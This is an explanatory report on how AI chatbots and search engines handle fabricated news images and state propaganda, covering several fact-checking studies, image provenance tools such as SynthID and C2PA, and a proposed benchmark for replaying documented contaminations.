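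Several of the fake pictures were about real events. A Ryanair passenger was nearly sucked out of a window, but Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane* noted that a popular picture of the broken window did not match the real photos of the damage. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all identified the picture as real. A search would have confirmed the accident, and the models may have treated that as evidence that the picture was real.

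Publishing a fact check often helped. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture then answered correctly, and Grok and one Gemini model referred to Full Fact's articles when they corrected other answers. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still said that a fake picture of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II space mission, was real. Grok stopped attributing an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

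Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake with genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates. The footage had a false caption, and the model labeled it AI-generated both before and after the fact check.

Some answers may have changed by chance. In Full Fact's separate project *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. No model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions, but some answers changed from one day to the next. Comparing one answer from before an article with one from after it therefore gives only weak evidence that the article caused the change. The answers that referred to the fact checks are stronger evidence.

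Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. But Google did this after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already online, so the retest can't show how the website would have answered earlier.

OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures and videos themselves. That may well have made the task harder, but it also resembles an ordinary news search, in which an assistant often reads the caption without examining the picture. If a model could not view a picture, its answer should have included that fact.

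### State propaganda in chatbots and search engines

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites and tracks false claims. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, with web access, while NPR tried them on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex.

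The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to begin by answering correctly or challenging the premise, analyse the premise or the sources accurately at some point, and reach the right conclusion. An answer that did only some of this counted as muddled.

NPR used a looser standard to compare chatbots with search engines. An AI answer failed if it did not challenge the story at all, and a page of search results failed if the only relevant links repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links.

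This standard favored the search engines, because a results page with nine misleading links and one good one would pass even though a user might never click the good one. That makes the chatbots' lead more impressive.

Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's came in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than 15, so Bing's poor result comes from a small number of answers. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions Bing had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. This protects users who ask those questions but doesn't show how Bing would handle new ones.

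In some answers, the assistant examined where a story came from. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. An assistant should give this kind of answer when many pages repeat one supplier's material.

Meta AI did much worse with a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The story came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI warned that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer and at the end.

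An assistant could have exposed the impersonation by looking for the story on Le Point's own website. The same check would have failed for SalamPix's picture of the Tehran street, because Deutsche Welle really had published it.

Claude cited state-aligned websites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Those websites may have misled it, or it may have cited them because it could find little else on the harder questions.

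NewsGuard's own audit in August 2025 found that chatbots gave false answers 35% of the time, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. The rate had doubled in a year, and Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) linked the increase to chatbots declining fewer questions and gaining access to the web, changes that also made them more useful. The 2025 audit and the 2026 test used different questions and scoring, so the difference between their results is a poor measure of progress.

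One failure from the 2025 war between Israel and Iran closely resembles the problem of counting copies. NewsGuard found that Perplexity's automated account on X had endorsed a false story about a Chinese cargo plane landing in Iran, citing "multiple credible reports" as confirmation.

### Which sources assistants cite on contested claims

A correct answer may still rest on poor sources. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, about health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They asked about each claim in six ways, three as a user who wanted to check it and three as a user who believed it, which produced 600 conversations with each assistant. They used the versions that ordinary users had in the second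 half of 2025.

The researchers rated the cited websites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, which scores about 8,000 websites for factual accuracy. Many of the cited websites counted as neither credible nor unreliable, so the two middle columns do not add up to 100%.

| Assistant | Sources per conversation | Credible sources | Unreliable sources | Conversations with a disinformation source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
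| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |

Unreliable sources were rare among the citations, but the OpenAI models cited so many pages that about one conversation in seven included a disinformation website. The four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources on the war in Ukraine, and roughly three-quarters of those had ties to Russian propaganda outlets.

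When GPT-5 switched on its "thinking" mode, 85.8% of its sources were credible, compared with 69.8% otherwise. It switched the mode on by itself in only 58 of the 600 conversations, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

Vykopal and colleagues also broke the answers into single factual statements and used a language model to check each one against the cited pages. The share supported by at least one cited page ranged from 74.1% for Qwen Chat to 86.0% for Perplexity. Qwen Chat rarely cited an unreliable source, but when it did, about 60% of the statements in the answer came from such sources, so a low average rate of unreliable citations can hide a few answers that rely heavily on them.

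Like any list of good and bad outlets, these ratings can't show when a trusted outlet has published fabricated material. The study's method would have counted a link to Deutsche Welle's picture of the Tehran street as credible support.

### Why these results are compatible

The assistants in these tests were often good at rejecting falsehoods that somebody had already debunked. NewsGuard had fact-checked all 15 stories in the NPR test, and some were seven months old. Vykopal and colleagues also took their claims from published fact checks. They reworded the claims, but the two OpenAI models still cited at least one fact-checking website in about 89% of conversations. The researchers acknowledge that their test is less informative about how assistants handle new claims, because most of the claims they used were long-lived.

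Full Fact's first round was harder because Full Fact had not yet published its rebuttals. Many of the questions were also about pictures and videos, for which a model may have little text to compare.

AI models can judge a claim more accurately when they have a published fact-check to read. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The best system scored 0.90 with the summaries, up from 0.27 without them, on a 0-to-1 accuracy scale that gives equal weight to each type of verdict.

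The reputation of whoever spreads a falsehood also matters. Assistants can often recognise a state propaganda website by its name, but a trusted outlet's name gives a false report more weight. The table sorts the tests by these two conditions.

| Who carries the falsehood | Somebody has published a rebuttal | Nobody has published one |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda sites or social media | NPR; Vykopal and colleagues; Full Fact's second round | Full Fact's first round |
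| A trusted outlet | No systematic test | No systematic test |

The division is approximate, since another organisation may have debunked some of Full Fact's items first. Still, a success rate of three-quarters on known propaganda should not be applied to a new fake in a respected newspaper, because known propaganda has rebuttals and a suspicious source, which the new fake lacks. A low score on unpublished fact checks would be an equally misleading guide to old, well-documented stories.

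### What a picture file can show

Until someone publishes a rebuttal, the picture may be the only evidence that it was fabricated. An assistant can check it for a watermark, a signed record in the file, or statistical traces that software can detect.

SynthID is an invisible watermark for identifying images made with Google's AI. It is a pattern in the picture itself, so it can survive some cropping and compression. An image without the watermark could still have come from an AI generator that doesn't use SynthID.

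C2PA is an open standard for recording where a file came from and how someone edited it. The program that makes or edits a picture writes a record, calculates a short digital fingerprint of the file, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the picture has changed since. A valid signature does not show that the caption is true, because someone could caption a genuine, signed photograph with the name of the wrong city. The record is also easy to lose, for example by taking a screenshot.

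Detection software works without the cooperation of whoever made the picture. It estimates how closely the picture resembles AI-generated examples, and it can flag authentic pictures or miss generated ones. An X user cited such estimates as evidence that Erfan Kouchari's authentic pictures of Niloofar Square were fake.

An assistant can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct watermark. In March 2026, a sharp picture of an American pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man circulated online, and some media outlets published it. AFP's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026) reported that the pilot seemed to have only four fingers on each hand and that the picture contained a SynthID watermark.

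But the scene was apparently real. A video of it had circulated since 2 March, satellite imagery confirmed the location, and reports that day described Kuwait mistakenly shooting down three American warplanes. AFP also found an earlier, blurry copy of the picture on Telegram, which detection tools classified as real. The video is probably better evidence, because a blurry picture contains less detail for software to analyze. Someone seems to have sharpened the photograph with Google's AI, which added details that weren't in the original.

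An assistant that treated the watermark as proof of a hoax would have denied a real event. A better answer would be: "AI altered this picture, so the pilot's face and hands may be wrong. A separate video supports the report that the pilot landed in Kuwait."

How much an alteration matters depends on the question. AFP found the same watermark on a picture of a fire near Erbil airport in Iraq. The original showed a much smaller fire and less smoke. Both versions are evidence of a fire, but the altered one is useless for judging its size. An AI-enhanced frame from a video of Alex Pretti's shooting was more dangerous, because some people mistook the phone in his hand for a weapon. That mistake could change whether viewers think the agents had a reason to shoot.

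### AI labels on genuine photographs

In November 2026 The New York Times told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027, the latest version of Adobe's photo editor, on assignments for the paper. It warned them by email that new features use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and can cause a photo's metadata to identify it as AI-generated, as Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026) reported. The paper's director of photography and one of the department's deputies gave the order, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins*.

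Adobe's programs automatically add a C2PA label when someone uses certain generative tools, and users cannot turn it off. Adobe says laws in California and the European Union require the label, according to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026). Photoshop also has an optional editing history, but turning that off does not remove the label. A user of Lightroom, another Adobe editor, discovered this after using a tool that removes small objects from a photo.

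It is not entirely clear which tools add a label. Adobe says only generative ones do, but the technology website The Verge reported that older features such as automatic selection may now count as AI. A photographer could therefore make a small edit to a genuine picture and send the newspaper a file with an AI label.

The label may indicate whether AI generated the whole picture or modified part of it, and may name the program and model. An assistant should read those details before it describes a picture as AI-generated. If the label indicates only that AI modified the picture, the assistant should look for the original or other pictures of the scene.

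A label is weaker evidence that a picture is AI-generated when more genuine photographs also have one. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the pictures in a search are AI-generated, and that 20% of those and 1% of genuine photographs have a readable label. The label then has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the probability that a picture is AI-generated from 10% to 69%. If editing software increases the share of genuine photographs with a label to 5%, the ratio falls to 4 and the probability reaches only 31%.

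A missing label is weak evidence in either case. With the first set of numbers, it lowers the probability only from 10% to 8%, because most of the fakes have no readable label either. The label may also be missing because the photographer used older software or a website removed the metadata.

All of these probabilities are about the picture. An AI label, like a kill notice, can remove the picture as evidence that a strike happened, but it does little to show that no strike happened.

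### A proposal: replaying a documented contamination

Researchers could fill the gap in the existing tests by using archived pages to replay a documented case of trusted outlets publishing fabricated material. They would give an assistant a search tool that returns only the pages available at a chosen time, with the original headlines, snippets, pictures and credit lines. The assistant would answer the same questions with the tool set to three different times: before anyone had raised doubts, just after the kill notice, and a week later.

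The collection should also contain true reports, including some with only one source. Kouchari's pictures of Niloofar Square would be a good match for SalamPix's picture of a Tehran street, since both reached respected outlets through Abaca.

| Moment | Good answer about the fake | Good answer about the true report |
|---|---|---|
| Before any doubts | Points out that every outlet used one supplier's picture | Names the photographer and any separate evidence |
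| After the kill notice | Explains the withdrawal and stops using the picture as evidence | Keeps its confidence, even if the same distributor handled the picture |
| A week later | Does the same, even if some copies still have no warning | Does not treat old doubts about the supplier as doubts about this picture |

**Confidence.** The assistant would give a probability that each picture is genuine. The penalty for each answer would be:

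penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The penalty is the squared difference between the assistant's stated probability that a picture is genuine and the outcome, which is 1 for a genuine picture and 0 for a fake. In a collection of 90 genuine pictures and ten fakes, an assistant that always answers 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.09. One that always answers 0.1 has an average penalty of 0.73, so distrusting every picture scores far worse than trusting every picture. An assistant that answers 0.9 for the genuine pictures and 0.1 for the fakes has an average penalty of 0.01. The researchers should report the penalty separately for each moment, because even a careful assistant may be unable to recognise a fake before the kill notice.

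**Revision.** It may never become clear whether a missile really hit the street, so the test needs another standard for confidence in the event. The researchers could run the same search with every page that relied on the fake removed. The assistant's answer would show how confident it would have been if the fake had never existed. Its revision score would be:

revision = (confidence before − confidence after) / (confidence before − confidence without the fake)

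If the assistant's confidence that the strike took place was 0.80 before the kill notice and would have been 0.20 without the fake, a drop to 0.20 gives a score of 1. A drop to 0.50 gives 0.5, so half of the fake's influence remains. A drop to 0.05 gives 1.25, which means the assistant has wrongly treated the withdrawal as evidence that no strike took place. The score is unstable if the fake barely changed the assistant's confidence, so the researchers should leave out such cases.

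Human graders who don't know which reports are false would record whether each answer states the claim as fact, attributes it to an outlet, names the root source or abstains. They would also check whether it cites a withdrawn page without a warning, counts copies of a report as separate confirmation, or says that an earlier answer has changed. To test whether the assistant discloses such changes, some conversations would have to continue across all three moments while others start afresh.

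The questions should ask about the picture and the event separately, and include both neutral and leading versions, as NPR's did. Because answers vary, each question should be run at least ten times. Each assistant would then give 12,000 answers (100 reports, four questions about each, three moments and ten runs), not counting the extra runs without the fake. Repeated runs make the measurement for each case more precise, but they do not add cases. Ten SalamPix pictures also count as only one case, because they belong to the same contamination.

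Old cases are also less reliable as tests because a model trained on reports about SalamPix may treat the pictures as suspect even when the search tool returns only pages from February 2026. The researchers could detect some of this by asking the questions without search. It would be safer to archive a broad range of news every day and build each test from contaminations discovered after the model's training ends. The archive would also preserve the early pages, which outlets often change or delete after the fabrication is exposed.

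Outside researchers usually can't make a commercial assistant search an archive instead of the live web. They could connect the model to their own search tool, but that would leave out the company's search system, which has a large effect on the answers. A developer could test the complete product, with independent auditors choosing the cases and keeping them secret until afterwards so that the company couldn't fix the assistant's answers to them in advance.
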